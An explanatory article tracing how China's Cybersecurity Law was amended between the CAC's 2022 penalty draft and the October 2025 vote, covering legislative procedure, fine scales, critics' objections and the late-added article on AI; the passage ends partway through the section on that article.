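# How China's Cybersecurity Law was amended, from the 2022 draft to the 2025 vote

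## The 2016 law and how China amends a statute

The Cybersecurity Law is China's basic statute on the security of computer networks. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body that passes most Chinese laws, adopted it on 7 November 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. The Standing Committee amended it for the first time on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment began in 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, made a proposal about the law's penalties. An article on artificial intelligence was added only in the last weeks before the vote, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the language on AI the most notable part of the amendment.

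The original law took about seventeen months to pass. The Standing Committee read the bill in June 2015, June 2016 and October 2016, according to *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, published by Geopolitechs, a site on Chinese technology policy. Wu reported from Beijing on the day of the vote that 154 of the 155 members present voted for the law and one abstained. It had seven chapters and 79 articles. Zhao Zeliang, then head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, described it to reporters as a comprehensive framework law. Later statutes filled in parts of that framework, which caused the trouble with the fines.

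### Duties and original fines

Most of the duties fall on "network operators". Article 76 defines these as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English text from a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy. This covers nearly every company with online systems. An operator must put someone in charge of security, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months and back up important data. It must also have an emergency plan, report incidents and check the real identity of users of certain services. The statute covers content control as well as technical security, because operators must stop the spread of information that Chinese law prohibits.

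The law places extra duties on operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks in fields such as power, finance and transport whose failure could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. These operators must run background checks on key staff, keep disaster-recovery backups and inspect their networks at least once a year. They must submit purchases that might affect national security to a government review. They must also keep personal information and important data from their operations in mainland China on the mainland, unless a security assessment clears the transfer abroad.

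The original fines for breaking these rules were low:

| Breach (penalty article in the 2016 law) | Fine on the company, in yuan | Fine on responsible individuals, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator neglects basic security duties (59) | 10,000–100,000 | 5,000–50,000 |
| Critical infrastructure operator neglects its security duties (59) | 100,000–1 million | 10,000–100,000 |
| Network operator fails to stop prohibited information (68) | 100,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
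| Critical infrastructure operator breaks the rules on keeping data in China (66) | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Critical infrastructure operator uses products without a passed security review (65) | 1–10 times the purchase price | 10,000–100,000 |
| Company infringes protected personal information (64) | 1–10 times the unlawful gains, or up to 1 million if there are none | 10,000–100,000 |

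A careless company risked even less than these sums suggest. Under Article 59, the authorities first ordered corrections and gave a warning. They could fine the operator only if it refused or if its neglect had done harm. Article 59 did not let them suspend a business or cancel its licence, as they could for several other breaches. An ordinary company that ignored its basic security duties, and then ignored the order to comply, faced at most 100,000 yuan, or about $13,700.

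### Why the law fell out of step in 2021

In 2021 China adopted the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and substantially revised the Administrative Penalty Law, the general statute on how authorities punish offences that are not crimes. The first two came with much larger fines. The law firm comparison in Mayer Brown's *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025) puts the maximum at 1 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law, 10 million under the Data Security Law, and 50 million or 5% of annual revenue under the Personal Information Protection Law. (The 1 million is right for fines in fixed sums. The multiples in Articles 64 and 65 could in principle come to more.)

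For a big company, the percentage matters more than the 50 million yuan figure. If a company's turnover in the previous year was 10 billion yuan, 5% is 500 million yuan, which is 5,000 times the most it could be fined under Article 59 for neglecting basic network security.

The statutes also overlapped. A company that mishandled its users' data could breach both the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The CAC enforced both, but their maximum fines were very different. By the autumn of 2022, the CAC had already used its newer powers to fine the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion for violating several laws.

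The revised Administrative Penalty Law was more lenient in some respects. A 2022 DigiChina analysis described the rules that the CAC was copying from that law into its own draft enforcement procedures, including a ban on fining the same violation twice and further grounds for sparing first-time offenders who corrected a minor breach. Bringing the Cybersecurity Law into line with all three statutes therefore meant both raising the maximum fines and allowing for leniency.

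China Briefing's *China Solicits Opinions on Amendment to Cybersecurity Law* reported in September 2022 that the CAC gave this as its reason for proposing an amendment. Xinhua's *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025) named the same three laws when the bill reached the legislature three years later.

### From draft to presidential order

Under Article 63 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), changes to a law go through the same steps as a new law. The *FAQs* on NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, explain that an amendment lists its changes article by article and leaves the rest of the law unchanged, while a "revision" replaces the whole text.

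The first step is drafting, usually led by an agency of the State Council (China's cabinet), an NPC committee, or the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional legal staff. The legislative history in NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the Legislative Affairs Commission and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as the two main drafters of this amendment. The second is the Communist Party name for the CAC, which enforces the law and also wrote the first version of its new penalties. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) uses the Chinese phrase "one body with two nameplates" for this arrangement, in which the CAC is both a state institution and a Party body.

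A drafter may ask the public for comments at this stage, and the CAC did so twice. It could close its first consultation after about two weeks because the Legislation Law's 30-day minimum for public comment applies only once a bill is on the Standing Committee's agenda.

A bill also needs a place in the legislative plans, and places are scarce because the Standing Committee typically meets only once every two months. The Legislative Affairs Commission drafts a plan for each five-year term and another for each year. According to Fan's profile of the commission, *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (2018, updated by NPC Observer in 2025), the Party leadership must approve the five-year plan before it can proceed. After the CAC released its first draft in 2022, the Cybersecurity Law amendment was included in the top category of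 the plan for the term that began in 2023, and in the annual plans for 2024 and 2025.

Next, someone with the right to submit bills has to submit this one. The Council of Chairpersons did so here. It consists of the Standing Committee's chairperson, vice-chairpersons and secretary-general, and also sets the agenda. The Legislation Law lists the other bodies that may submit bills, including the State Council and the Supreme People's Court. Neither of the amendment's two drafters is on the list, which is probably why the Council submitted the bill.

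A reading is one round of deliberation at one session. At the first reading, the sponsor explains the bill to the full meeting and members discuss it in small groups. The draft then normally goes out for public comment, and the Legislative Affairs Commission also sends it to provinces, ministries and experts. The National People's Congress (2026) mentions local "legislative outreach offices" as another channel for comments.

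The Constitution and Law Committee then revises the text, and is the only body that can formally put an amended version of a pending bill before the members. In practice it relies heavily on the Legislative Affairs Commission. According to Fan, the Committee has nineteen members, about eleven of them full-time, and no support staff of its own, while the Commission has more than 200 employees. The Commission recommends changes and passes on summaries of the comments, but not the originals. Some scholars have found that it can filter out views that the leadership dislikes.

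The 2025 timetable was tight. Public comment ran from 12 September to 11 October, according to *National People's Congress opened public consultation on Cybersecurity Law (Draft Amendment)*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. The committee reviewed the draft article by article on 28 September, almost two weeks before the comment period closed, and met again on 15 October.

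A bill normally goes through three readings before a vote. Article 33 of the Legislation Law allows a vote after two if "all parties have, in the main, reached a consensus". An amendment with that degree of consensus may pass after one, as may any bill in an emergency. The Cybersecurity Law amendment took two readings, with 50 days between the first reading and the vote. Bills with three readings averaged about ten months in the 2018–2023 term, by NPC Observer's count. The Legislation Law does not define consensus. In its October report, the committee called the draft "relatively mature" and recommended adoption at the same session, but did not specify who had agreed to what.

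To pass, a bill needs votes from a majority of all Standing Committee members, including those who are absent, which means 88 of 175. Only one bill, an amendment to the Highway Law, has ever failed to get its majority, so the real changes to a bill happen before the vote. The president then promulgates the law by an order, which is a formality because he has no veto. Order No. 61 promulgated the Cybersecurity Law amendment and heads the text in Lexis China's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025).

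### The records and their limits

The first document in the file is the explanation of the bill, dated 8 September 2025. By law, it must cover why the change is necessary and feasible, the bill's main contents, any constitutional issues, and how the drafters handled major disagreements. It is the best source for what the drafters wanted, though it is also their argument for the bill. It covers only the bill as it stood at the first reading, so later additions, including the article on AI, have no drafters' explanation.

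The main source for later changes is the Constitution and Law Committee's report on the results of deliberation, dated 24 October. It lists each important change with the kinds of people who asked for it. The committee's report on the second draft of the original law, in DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* (2016), is a good example of this style. Some departments, enterprises and experts wanted the duty to store data in China to cover only data from operations inside the country. Some localities, departments and members of the public wanted it to cover important business data too. The committee "researched the matter" and wrote both points into the text. The report omits which ministries or companies were on each side, how many people wrote in, and any proposals the committee turned down without comment.

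The report on suggestions for revision, dated 27 October, was written between the second reading and the vote, when the committee makes its final changes in response to the members' group discussions, so any late edits should appear there. It is also the record least certain to be published, because Article 62 of the Legislation Law requires publication of the explanation and the report on results but does not mention this report.

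The shorter procedure also produced fewer documents. A bill with three readings gets an additional committee report at the second reading, which the 2016 law has and the 2025 amendment lacks. NPC Observer also has no vote count for the amendment. The Commission's summaries of public comments are internal, and the committee's report does not describe any instructions from the Party leadership, whose views the revisers take into account.

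The Commission's press briefings are another source. Its spokesman, Wang Xiang, outlined the coming changes the day before the second reading, according to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025).

The table below shows the sequence of events. Its start date for the CAC's first consultation comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation opened on Cybersecurity Law amendments*; NPC Observer gives the date as 12 September.

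| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14–29 September 2022 | CAC's first public consultation |
| 28 March–27 April 2025 | CAC's second public consultation |
| 8 September 2025 | First reading opens; explanation of the bill |
| 12 September–11 October 2025 | NPC's public consultation |
| 28 September and 15 October 2025 | Constitution and Law Committee meets on the draft |
| 23 October 2025 | Legislative Affairs Commission briefs the press |
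| 24 October 2025 | Second reading opens; report on the results of deliberation |
| 27 October 2025 | Report on suggestions for revision |
| 28 October 2025 | Vote and presidential order |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended law takes effect |

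## The regulator's first draft, September 2022

The CAC's first draft, dated 12 September 2022, was entirely about penalties. The CAC published it on 14 September and took comments until 29 September. Its seven provisions replaced the twelve penalty articles from 59 to 70 and left the duties in the rest of the law unchanged. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2022) told clients of the law firm JunHe in *Cybersecurity Law Exposure Draft Released* that network operators would get no new compliance obligations. But the maximum fine on an ordinary company for neglecting basic security would rise from 100,000 yuan to at least 50 million.

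### The CAC's reasons

The CAC first explained that it wanted to align the Cybersecurity Law with the three statutes of 2021. It then gave a reason for each of four groups of changes. *数据合规时事速递* (2022), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (环球律师事务所), includes these reasons and quotes the seven provisions in full.

The CAC wanted to adjust the types and sizes of penalties for network operation security violations, based on how the existing rules had worked. It called critical information infrastructure the nerve centre of the economy and society, and wanted its operators to carry more responsibility. It also wanted to merge scattered penalties for online content and cover prohibited material that no other law punished. The Personal Information Protection Law already had a full set of penalties for misuse of personal information, so the CAC proposed a cross-reference to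 that law.

Alignment explains the source of the new maximum fine, which the CAC took from the Personal Information Protection Law, but it is a weaker argument for choosing that amount. The Data Security Law caps fines at 10 million yuan, and neglecting firewalls is arguably closer to that law's subject than to the misuse of personal data.

### The four groups of changes

| Breach | Fine on the company in the 2016 law, in yuan | Fine in the 2022 draft, in yuan |
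|---|---|---|
| Network operator neglects basic security duties | 10,000–100,000 | Up to 1 million; if "particularly serious", 1–50 million or up to 5% of turnover |
| Critical infrastructure operator neglects its security duties | 100,000–1 million | Same as the row above |
| Critical infrastructure operator uses products without a passed security review | 1–10 times the purchase price | 1–10 times the purchase price, or up to 5% of turnover |
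| Critical infrastructure operator breaks the rules on keeping data in China | 50,000–500,000 | As in other laws |
| Network operator fails to stop prohibited information | 100,000–500,000 | Up to 1 million; if "particularly serious", 1–50 million or up to 5% of turnover |
| Company publishes prohibited information | As in other laws | As in other laws; where they have no penalty, same as the row above |
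| Company infringes protected personal information | 1–10 times the unlawful gains, or up to 1 million if there are none | As in other laws |

The CAC merged four penalty articles on network operation into one scale. At the lowest level, the authorities would order the company to correct the problem and give it a warning or a public reprimand. If the company refused, or if the circumstances were "serious", they could fine it up to 1 million yuan. They could also suspend its business, close its website, or revoke its permits or business licence. Responsible individuals would pay fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

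In "particularly serious" cases, authorities at provincial level or above could impose the 50 million yuan or 5% fine and also fine responsible individuals 100,000 to 1 million yuan. They could also ban those individuals for "a certain period" from serving as directors, supervisors or senior managers of related companies, or from holding key posts in network security and operation. The draft set no minimum or maximum length for the ban.

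A comparison of the old and proposed penalties by Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, shows that the 2016 law allowed suspension and licence revocation for only two of the breaches on this scale: failing to check users' identities, and breaking the rules on security testing and on publishing security information. The draft extended these sanctions to every breach on the scale. It also added a penalty for selling critical network equipment or security products without the required certification, for which the 2016 law had none. The comparison also shows that the 2016 law already contained two measures that Dong and colleagues list as new: a penalty for refusing to help the police and state security, and job bans for hackers. It barred anyone with a criminal conviction for hacking from key network posts for life, and anyone with a lesser police penalty for five years.

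The same group of changes covered people who set up websites or chat groups for fraud and other crimes. The CAC set the same fines for them as for hackers, which doubled the maximum for an individual from 500,000 to 1 million yuan. Detention stayed at up to 15 days.

The draft put operators of critical information infrastructure on the same scale of penalties as everyone else. For a "serious" breach, the middle of the scale, it kept their maximum fine of 1 million yuan but removed the minimum of 100,000 yuan. A power company could therefore have received a smaller fine than before, although it would now also have risked losing its licence. The possible fines went up only in "particularly serious" cases.

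The CAC was much stricter about purchases. According to Mok's (2022) summary of the article in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Decision on Amending the «PRC Cybersecurity Law»*, an operator that used a product that had not passed a security review would have to stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the price or up to 5% of turnover. Here the 5% maximum applied however serious the breach was. For an operator with a turnover of 2 billion yuan that bought a server for 1 million yuan without the review, the maximum fine would have risen from 10 million yuan to 100 million. The fine on responsible individuals stayed at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and this article had no job ban.

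For data that had to stay in China, the CAC replaced the fine with a reference to other laws. The Data Security Law allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for sending important data abroad, and the Personal Information Protection Law set higher limits for personal information.

The draft penalised online content violations on the same scale as network operation violations, including job bans, and added confiscation of unlawful gains. These penalties applied to operators that failed to remove their users' prohibited posts and, for the first time, to operators that had no system for handling complaints. The 2016 law had left penalties for publishing prohibited information entirely to other statutes. The CAC's draft let the authorities use the new scale when those statutes had no penalty for a particular kind of material. The long list of prohibited material in Article 12 runs from inciting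 subversion to spreading false information that disrupts economic or social order. Article 12 applies to any individual or organisation, so this provision was not limited to platforms.

The change on personal information was the most modest of the four. It removed the older, lower fines, leaving the authorities to apply the scale of fines in the Personal Information Protection Law.

### 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover

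The full formula therefore applied to neglecting network security, failing to control users' content, and publishing prohibited information that no other law punished. Only the 5% part applied to purchases made without a security review. The formula did not apply to hacking or running criminal websites, for which the maximum fine was 1 million yuan.

The 5% limit is higher than the fixed limit of 50 million yuan only for companies whose turnover in the previous year was above 1 billion yuan. For a company with a turnover of 2 billion yuan, it is 100 million yuan, twice the fixed limit.

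The CAC joined the two limits with "or" (或者) and did not add "whichever is higher". On the most natural reading, the authority may apply either limit, so the company in the example risks a fine of up to 100 million yuan. A defence lawyer could argue that the lower limit applies, and nothing in the seven provisions rules this out.

The CAC's practice points to the first reading. Two months earlier it had fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about 160 times the fixed limit, in a case that involved the same formula in the Personal Information Protection Law. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2022) suggested that this might be the first fine to reach that law's maximum. The law firm also noted speculation that the CAC had based the fine on the whole Didi group's turnover. The 2022 draft also left open which turnover to use. SESEC, a European standards office in China, advised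 foreign companies to watch whether the final text defined "turnover" as sales in China or worldwide. The worldwide definition could make a multinational's maximum fine many times higher.

### No provision on AI

The seven provisions deal with networks, equipment, software, data and published information. None mentions artificial intelligence, algorithms or machine-generated content. A company that offered an AI service online would have faced the same fines as any other network operator.

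Chinese legislators were already working on AI outside the Cybersecurity Law. The same Global Law Office newsletter reports that Shenzhen published a local regulation to promote its AI industry on 5 September, a week before the date on the CAC's draft. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, two months after the consultation closed.

### Supporters and critics

Zuo Xiaodong, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, welcomed the draft. He told Cao (2022), in *Cybersecurity law violators to face heavier penalties*, that the existing law imposed similar fines on internet giants and small online companies, which did little to deter the giants. He also defended the job bans, blaming poor security largely on employers who did not take it seriously. Wang Sixin, a law professor at the Communication University of China, pointed out that the European Union already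 tied fines to revenue.

The draft also fit the CAC's tougher approach to enforcement that year. Shen's *China eyes steeper cybersecurity fines to intimidate offenders* quotes a vice-minister's remark from August that internet law enforcement should "grow teeth" and that punishments should "make one's heart jump". Linklaters' *China proposes to amend the Cybersecurity Law* places the draft in a sequence with the fines of July, a new enforcement bureau announced in August and the draft enforcement procedures of early September, and concludes that the CAC was moving from writing rules to enforcing them. It also warns companies about the public reprimand, a non-monetary penalty that can do lasting damage to a reputation.

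The critics mostly accepted that fines should rise, but their main worry was how much discretion enforcers would have. The seven provisions did not define "serious" or "particularly serious", and the word "particularly" was all that separated a maximum of 1 million yuan from one of 50 million or more. SESEC thought that this left the final punishment almost entirely to the enforcers and made room for abuse of power. The European Chamber (2022), which represents European companies in China, called the revision a positive sign but noted that nobody yet knew which authority would assess severity, or how. Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Brief Comments On Draft Amendment Of China's Cybersecurity Law* (2022) similarly noted that the existing provisions did not make clear which companies counted as operators of critical information infrastructure, and that in practice companies mostly found out when the regulator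 notified them. Some companies might therefore not have known that the 5% fine for purchases applied to them.

SESEC's most serious objection was that a company could follow every rule, suffer an unexpected attack and still be fined. The wording gives this some support, because the penalty scale for network operation covered operators that breached their duties "or" caused consequences such as harm to network security. Read literally, it did not require a breach. The CAC may well not have intended that, but the seven provisions contain no defence for companies that complied. They also include none of the leniency rules from the revised Administrative Penalty Law, one of the three laws the CAC wanted to align with. SESEC also worried about who would be held responsible inside a company, since a firm could appoint a head of security without giving that person real authority.

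The other concern was whether fines would be proportionate. The European Chamber contrasted the draft with EU rules, which take account of an operator's role in the market and exempt many small and medium-sized firms. China Briefing expected most cases to involve smaller companies, for which the stakes would rise significantly. For a company with a turnover of 20 million yuan, 5% is 1 million yuan, but the fixed limit of 50 million yuan is two and a half times its annual turnover. Zuo was right that the percentage would make fines on giants meaningful, but the fixed limit did nothing to protect small companies, which had to rely on the authorities' restraint.

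### Two and a half years without a new text

*Tightening Penalties for Violations of the Cybersecurity Law*, by the advisory firm Rödl & Partner (November 2022), called the draft "likely to be passed in its existing form", but the CAC did not publish a new version until 28 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert lists the 2022 draft as "processing consultation" from 29 September 2022, with no later step.

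The amendment was still in the legislative plans, and the old fines stayed in force. In July 2025 the Beijing police (北京市公安局) drafted penalty guidelines that still used the original fine range for neglecting basic security, 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and split it into a lower and an upper half.

No source explains why the CAC took so long, so any explanation is conjecture. The draft came out about six months before a new legislature took office, and the amendment then had to be added to the new legislature's plans. This could explain the delay in 2023, but hardly all of 2024. The amendment may also not have been urgent, because the CAC could already impose enormous fines under the Personal Information Protection Law, as it had on Didi. However, that law is of little use against a company that neglects its network without putting personal information at risk.

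The drafters may also have disagreed about the size of the fines. According to the law firm Fangda, the maximum fine in the law as passed is 10 million yuan, a fifth of the fixed sum in the 2022 draft, so someone apparently decided that the CAC's figure was too high. It is unknown whether any such disagreement caused the delay or only arose when work resumed.

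## The March 2025 draft and the first reading in September

The CAC lowered the maximum fine before the legislature took up the bill. Its second draft, released on 28 March 2025, set the maximum at 10 million yuan, down from 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The bill that reached the Standing Committee on 8 September had the same maximum, as did the law that passed in October.

The CAC may not have chosen the new figure alone. It opened the consultation "in cooperation with the relevant departments", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on Cybersecurity Law (Second Draft)*. The amendment's other main drafter was the Legislative Affairs Commission.

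The legislature had planned to take up the bill in 2024 but held no first reading that year. The Standing Committee listed the amendment again in its 2025 plan, published on 14 May, according to ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression. The CAC's second consultation had ended two and a half weeks earlier.

### A lower maximum, with no official reason

Hunton's *China Regulator Proposes Amendments to Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that the stated aim was still alignment with the three statutes of 2021. Alignment alone cannot explain the change, because the September 2022 draft had the same aim and set a maximum fine five times as high.

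In the most plausible account, from the law firm Mayer Brown, the March draft followed the Data Security Law's maximum fine instead of the Personal Information Protection Law's. A smaller fixed maximum also partly answered the complaint that the 2022 fines were disproportionate for small companies. But this is the firm's interpretation of the numbers, and no official source explains why the drafters switched models.

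The 5% limit also disappeared from the article on purchases without a security review, where the maximum fine went back to ten times the purchase price, as in the 2016 law.

The March draft kept the turnover-based fine only for violations involving personal information, which it referred to the Personal Information Protection Law. That law still allows fines of up to 5% of turnover. Large consumer platforms therefore benefited less from the new maximum than it suggests, since a serious security failure at one will often expose its users' data. The change mattered more to companies such as power and water suppliers, whose systems can fail disastrously without exposing personal information.

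### Fines by consequence

Unlike the 2022 draft, the March draft tied the higher fines for neglecting security duties to specific kinds of damage.

The draft allowed the authorities to fine a network operator 10,000 to 50,000 yuan immediately for a minor breach of some duties, as well as warning it and ordering it to correct the problem. Neither the 2016 law nor the lowest level of the 2022 draft allowed a fine at that point. If the operator refused to correct the problem, or if its breach harmed network security, the fine rose to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. For operators of critical information infrastructure, the fine in these cases was 100,000 to 1 million yuan, restoring the separate treatment that the 2022 draft had removed.

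The next level set a maximum of 2 million yuan for large data leaks, the partial loss of critical infrastructure's functions, and other serious consequences. ARTICLE 19 describes this as double the old maximum, which is true for critical infrastructure, but for an ordinary company it was twenty times the old maximum of 100,000 yuan. The 10 million yuan maximum applied when critical infrastructure lost its main functions, or when the consequences for network security were otherwise "particularly serious".

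In severe cases the authorities could also suspend the business, close its websites and apps, or revoke its licences, and could fine responsible individuals up to 1 million yuan. The 2022 draft's open-ended job bans do not appear in Mayer Brown's or Hunton's summary of the March draft, so the drafters probably dropped them.

These levels addressed part of the criticism about discretion, because a company could now see what sort of damage would lead to which fine. But the authorities still had much to interpret. If an attack cut off electricity to one district of a city, they would have to decide whether the grid operator had lost some of its functions or its main one. The maximum fine would be 2 million yuan in the first case and 10 million yuan in the second. Each level also had an open category for comparable consequences.

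Because fines depend on damage, the heaviest ones apply only after the harm that the law is supposed to prevent. An infrastructure operator that ignores its duties for years but by luck avoids serious damage faces at most 1 million yuan, even if it refuses an order to improve. A more careful operator could face ten times as much for a single lapse that does great damage.

### One failure under every version

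The table shows the maximum fine for two hypothetical operators of critical information infrastructure, a power company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan and a water company with a turnover of 100 million yuan. In each case, the operator neglects its security duties and an attacker shuts down the main functions of its system.

| Version | Maximum fine | Power company, in yuan | Water company, in yuan |
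|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 law | 1 million yuan | 1 million (0.01% of turnover) | 1 million (1%) |
| 2022 draft | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 500 million (5%) | 50 million (50%) |
| March 2025 draft | 10 million yuan | 10 million (0.1%) | 10 million (10%) |
| First-reading draft, September 2025 | 10 million yuan | 10 million (0.1%) | 10 million (10%) |
| Law as adopted, October 2025 | 10 million yuan | 10 million (0.1%) | 10 million (10%) |

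The 2022 figures are correct only if the authorities would have called the failure "particularly serious" and could have applied the higher of the two limits. If they had called it "serious", the maximum would have been 1 million yuan, the same as before. From March 2025, the text itself placed the loss of main functions in the top category. Mayer Brown (2025) confirmed in December that the adopted law has the same 10 million yuan maximum for this case.

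The power company's maximum fine is ten times higher under the adopted law than under the 2016 law, but only a fiftieth of what the CAC first proposed. For the water company, the same 10 million yuan maximum is a tenth of a year's turnover. Zuo defended the CAC's first draft in 2022 by arguing that the existing law punished giants and small companies alike, and the adopted law's fixed maximum has the same problem at a higher amount.

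### Equipment, data and leniency

The March draft also penalised companies that sell critical network equipment or security products without the required certification or testing. The 2022 draft had applied its general scale of penalties to these sellers, but the March draft gave them a separate article, which SESEC's *China Seeks Public Opinions on the Second Amendment to Cybersecurity Law* identifies as the new Article 61. The authorities could confiscate the products and the unlawful gains, and impose a fine of one to three times those gains. A seller with no unlawful gains would pay up to 100,000 yuan.

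The maximum fine later rose to five times the gains in the adopted law, Fangda reports. For a company that made 200,000 yuan from untested firewalls, the maximum rose from 600,000 yuan in the March draft to 1 million in the law. China Daily's detailed account of the September bill does not give the multiple, so the increase could have come at the first reading or after it. Fangda adds that the penalty appears to be independent of product liability, so a seller might also have to compensate its customers.

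Under the 2016 law, infrastructure operators that used a product that had not passed a security review faced a fine and had to stop using it. The March draft kept both measures and added that the authorities could order operators to reduce any effect on national security, which might mean checking or replacing other systems that the product had been connected to.

According to Hunton's summary, the draft left the penalties for violations involving personal information and other important data to the two data laws, much as the 2022 draft had.

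The most generous change was on leniency, which the 2022 draft had left out. According to Hunton, the authorities could reduce or waive a penalty in three situations:

- The operator removed or reduced the harm it had caused.
- The violation was minor and caused no harm, and the operator corrected it promptly.
- It was a first violation with minor harm, and the operator corrected it promptly.

The draft also made the authorities responsible for writing benchmarks for their penalties. This was a second response to the complaint about discretion, though it let the authorities set their own limits.

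### The bill of 8 September

Most of the first-reading draft came from the March text. *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, describes the bill as "mirroring" the CAC's version. The fullest account is China Daily's *High penalties suggested for data breaches* (2025). It reports fines of 500,000 to 10 million yuan for the two upper levels, with the same examples of damage as in March. If critical infrastructure lost its main functions, the individuals directly responsible would pay 200,000 to 1 million yuan. Violations that involved storing or transferring personal information and important data abroad would be handled under the two data laws.

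The main addition since March appears to be a new ground for leniency, evidence that the operator was not at fault. China Daily lists this ground, but neither law firm's summary of the CAC's draft does. It gives a defence to a company that followed the rules and was attacked anyway, the case that had worried SESEC in 2022. The company presumably has to produce the evidence itself, so records of inspections, updates and staff training become more useful.

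For online content, the bill penalised operators that failed to stop the transmission of prohibited information, delete it, keep records of it or report it to the authorities. The basic fine was 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If the effects were "particularly severe", the operator could be fined 2 million to 10 million yuan and lose its licence, and responsible individuals could be fined 200,000 to 1 million yuan. The 10 million yuan maximum, already in the March draft, was the same as for the worst damage to infrastructure. The bill gave examples of such damage, but China Daily mentions none for content, so the authorities seem to have kept much more freedom to decide which content cases qualified.

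It is less clear when the drafters changed the article on foreign actors. In DigiChina's translation of the 2016 law, the article covers foreign organisations and individuals who attack China's critical information infrastructure and cause serious consequences, and it allows the authorities to freeze their assets. The law firm CMS finds that Article 77 of the adopted law applies more broadly and has a lower threshold for liability. Neither the law firms' summaries of the March draft nor the press accounts of the September bill mention this change. It may have been in the draft or the bill without attracting attention, or the drafters may have added it after the first reading.

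Wang Ruihe, a deputy director of the Legislative Affairs Commission, explained the bill to the Standing Committee. He said cybersecurity risks had become more prominent in recent years and that intrusions, attacks and the spread of illegal information were frequent. He said the law therefore needed better coordination with related legislation, a better system of liability and heavier penalties for some offences. The CAC had made most of these points in 2022, though Wang put more weight on the growing threat. In China Daily's account, he gave no figures for the threat and did not discuss the move from 5% of turnover to fixed amounts.

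The bill had no provision on artificial intelligence. Xinhua and China Daily did not mention AI in their reports on the first reading, and the commission's spokesman, Wang Xiang, told the press on 23 October that the drafters planned to add an article on AI to the first-reading text. According to CCTV News, Wang described the amendment's approach to legal liability as a "small incision" (小切口), meaning a narrow change that leaves most of the statute alone. That is a fair description of the September bill, which, like the CAC's first draft, was about penalties.

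### The public consultation

The NPC's month-long consultation on the bill drew 162 opinions, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law to better promote, regulate sound AI development* (2025). MLex reports that they came from 108 contributors, including individuals, legislative liaison offices and other entities.

The 162 opinions are a small response for a law that covers nearly every company with online systems. The drafters probably received more advice than this, because the Legislative Affairs Commission also asks for advice directly. Companies had already had two chances to comment. The count does not show how many opinions supported the bill or led to a change.

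### ARTICLE 19's objections

ARTICLE 19 had published its criticism of the March draft before the first reading. It argued that the amendment strengthened censorship and surveillance as core parts of cybersecurity policy, and that the drafters were adding to the 2016 law's restrictions on expression instead of addressing new technical vulnerabilities. It expected heavier fines to mean harsher punishment for anyone who did not follow the Communist Party's priorities online, because the Party often uses the law for its own ends.

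Its criticism of the content rules is well founded. Operators already had to stop prohibited information, including material from abroad, so the amendment did not create this form of censorship. But it raised the maximum fine for a company from 500,000 to 10 million yuan without specifying the "particularly serious" effects that trigger it. A cautious platform will delete more than the law requires, since it faces no comparable risk for removing a lawful post.

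ARTICLE 19 suggests that the state is outsourcing supervision to managers by threatening them with personal fines of up to 1 million yuan. It gives the old maximum as 200,000 yuan, but the maximum for neglecting security duties or failing to stop prohibited content was 100,000. The higher fines may well make managers take security more seriously, which is the official purpose, but they also give managers a personal reason to over-censor.

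ARTICLE 19 also worried that the authorities could use a proposed Article 64 against security researchers and providers of VPNs, the tools that people use to get around China's internet controls. The proposal included heavier penalties for activities that endanger cybersecurity and for supplying software, technical support or money for them. This concern is more speculative, because the 2016 law already prohibited such help, and in DigiChina's translation the ban on technical support and funding applies only to people who clearly know what the help is for. A researcher who publishes a flaw in good faith could argue that this wording excludes them, though a VPN provider would have a weaker case. ARTICLE 19 itself points out that China had already effectively criminalised VPNs.

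These objections reflect a disagreement about what cybersecurity means. Wang Ruihe listed the spread of illegal information with intrusions and attacks, as threats of the same kind. ARTICLE 19 agrees that networks need protection from attacks, but says protecting infrastructure must be kept separate from controlling information. The bill reflected Wang's view, and changing that would have meant rewriting the duties in the 2016 law, which the drafters had not set out to do.

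## The second reading, the article on AI and the law in force

A bill about penalties gained an article on artificial intelligence between its first reading in September and the vote on 28 October 2025. In the *October 2025* issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, Changhao (2025) calls the article China's first statutory provision on AI governance. The Constitution and Law Committee recommended it along with tougher penalties, an article on Party leadership and a clause on personal information.

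### How the AI article entered the bill

After the first reading, the committee and the Legislative Affairs Commission heard local views in Beijing and discussed open questions with government departments, according to the committee's report of 24 October, which Geopolitechs published in English. Officials from the CAC, which had written the first version of the penalties the legislature was revising, attended the committee's meeting on 28 September.

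The report does not specify whether the committee decided on an AI article at that meeting or at the next one, on 15 October. If it decided at the earlier meeting, almost two weeks of public comments came too late to prompt the decision.

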